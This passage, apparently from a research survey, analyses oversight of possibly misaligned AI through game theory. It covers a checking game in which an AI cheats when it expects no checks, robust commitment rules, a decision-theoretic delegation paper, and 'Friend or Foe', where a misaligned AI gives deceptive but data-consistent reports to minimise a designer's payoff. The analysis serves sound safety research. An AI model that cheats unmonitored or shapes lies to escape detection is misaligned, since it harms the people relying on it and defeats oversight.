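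This method's predictions depend on what the modeller assumes at the lowest level. One example is the AI that wrongly thinks its overseer puts the probability of misalignment at 0.4. If it thinks she expects it to comply, it predicts no checks and always cheats, and she loses 4. If it instead thinks she expects cheating, it predicts a check every time and always complies, and she loses nothing. Adding another level of belief reverses both results. In games where each player wants to outguess the other, the method replaces the common prior with an assumption that may be just as hard to verify.

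### Rules that ask less of the overseer's prior

An overseer may not need to predict the AI exactly if she can choose rules that work for many possible beliefs. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that players pursuing their own goals produce the result the designer wants. Designers usually rely on a common prior, but in *robust mechanism design* they look for rules that perform well across a wide range of beliefs.

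Commitment already provides some of this robustness in the checking game. A careful overseer who publicly commits to checking a random quarter of her tasks loses 0.25 whether 5% or 40% of AIs are misaligned. An overseer who believes 5% are misaligned would also choose this rule, since she expects to lose 0.5 without it. She would prefer it at any probability of misalignment above 2.5%, whereas without commitment she checks only if her probability is above 10%.

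The rule still depends on how likely the AI thinks checks are to work. If it puts that probability at d, the overseer has to check at a rate of at least 1/(4d) to deter it, and if d is below 0.25, no rate is high enough. Her own estimate doesn't affect this threshold, so in the open disagreement she would gain more by demonstrating to the AI that her checks work than by promising more of them. If her checks always work, checking every task still limits her loss to 1, whatever the AI believes or knows about her.

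#### Deciding from the overseer's own beliefs

Much of the theory of delegation still starts from the overseer's probabilities. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an overseer should let an AI decide for her, given her uncertainty about its values, its accuracy and the options open to it. They prove that letting it make every kind of decision requires her to consider it near-perfectly aligned, meaning that she would come to share its preferences once she learned what it believes and wants. For a particular kind of decision, delegating to a misaligned AI may be better than deciding herself if it is accurate enough or can do things that she cannot.

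Herrmann and colleagues calculate all these benefits using the overseer's own probabilities. An overseer who puts the probability of misalignment at 5% when the right figure is 40% could follow the theory perfectly and still delegate when she should not.

#### Limiting what a misaligned AI can do

*Friend or Foe* requires less of the designer, who decides which patients should receive a treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who does not is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. She knows from past data what share of patients needs the treatment. She can give the AI one more attribute of each patient, such as a heartbeat pattern, without knowing how it relates to their need. The AI knows the relationship and reports it, and she treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

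An aligned AI reports the truth, and a misaligned AI tries to make the human's payoff as low as possible. The misaligned AI's report must agree with the past data and how common the attribute is, or the human would detect the lie.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the attribute. In the best case, these are the same people, the AI says so, and the designer receives 0.4. In the worst case, they are also the same people, but the AI reports that no patients with the attribute need treatment and that two-thirds of those without it do. This report fits the data, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and receives −0.6.

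She can limit the harm by choosing a rarer attribute. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and she reveals an attribute that only 10% have. The AI cannot persuade her to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and only 30% need it. The most she can gain or lose is 0.1. She can set this limit without knowing whether the AI is aligned.

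How much she should reveal depends on α, the weight she gives the worst case, which can be thought of as her probability that the AI is misaligned. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, she should reveal an attribute as common as the need for treatment if α is below 1/2, and nothing if α is above 1/2.

For shares between a third and two-thirds, there is also a middle option, in which she gives the AI a little influence. When 40% need treatment, the options are:

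| Weight on the worst case | What she reveals | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | An attribute that 40% have | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Above 1/2 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With several groups of patients, she should cut back the AI's influence one group at a time as α rises. Among the groups in which between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, she should start with the one furthest from 50%. For example, if 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment, she should cut back the AI's influence on the first when α reaches 0.125 and on the second when it reaches about 0.48.

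She can do better if she can choose attributes she knows are informative in only one direction. When at most a third of patients need treatment, the best choice for intermediate values of α is an attribute that could prove someone needs treatment but could never prove they don't. If 30% need treatment and α is 1/2, she should reveal an attribute that picks out about 16% of patients, while knowing that at least 16% of any group the AI could name need treatment. Her best case is then a gain of about 0.16, and her worst is a loss of about 0.11. Without that guarantee, the possible gain and loss would be equal, and at this α she would expect no benefit from using the AI.

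Large errors in the designer's prior do little harm under these rules. Suppose again that she puts misalignment at 0.05 when 0.4 is right. If 30% of patients need treatment, and she has no guarantee about the attribute, she reveals the same attribute with either prior, so her error has no effect. If 40% need treatment, she reveals the more common attribute when she should have chosen the rarer one. Her expected payoff, weighted by the true probabilities of alignment and misalignment, is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 instead of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the checking game, the same error raised her loss from 1 to 4.

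Reversed information asymmetry also does less damage here. In the worst case, the AI already knows the facts and her decision rule and wants to hurt her, so learning more about her beliefs would not let it do more harm.

The protection depends on the past data being right, because those data limit the AI's lies. An overseer of an AI that writes code may have no equivalent of the hospital's records, such as a reliable figure for how many back doors to expect. *Friend or Foe* also assumes a single decision and an AI that is either completely aligned with the designer or completely opposed. It leaves partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work.
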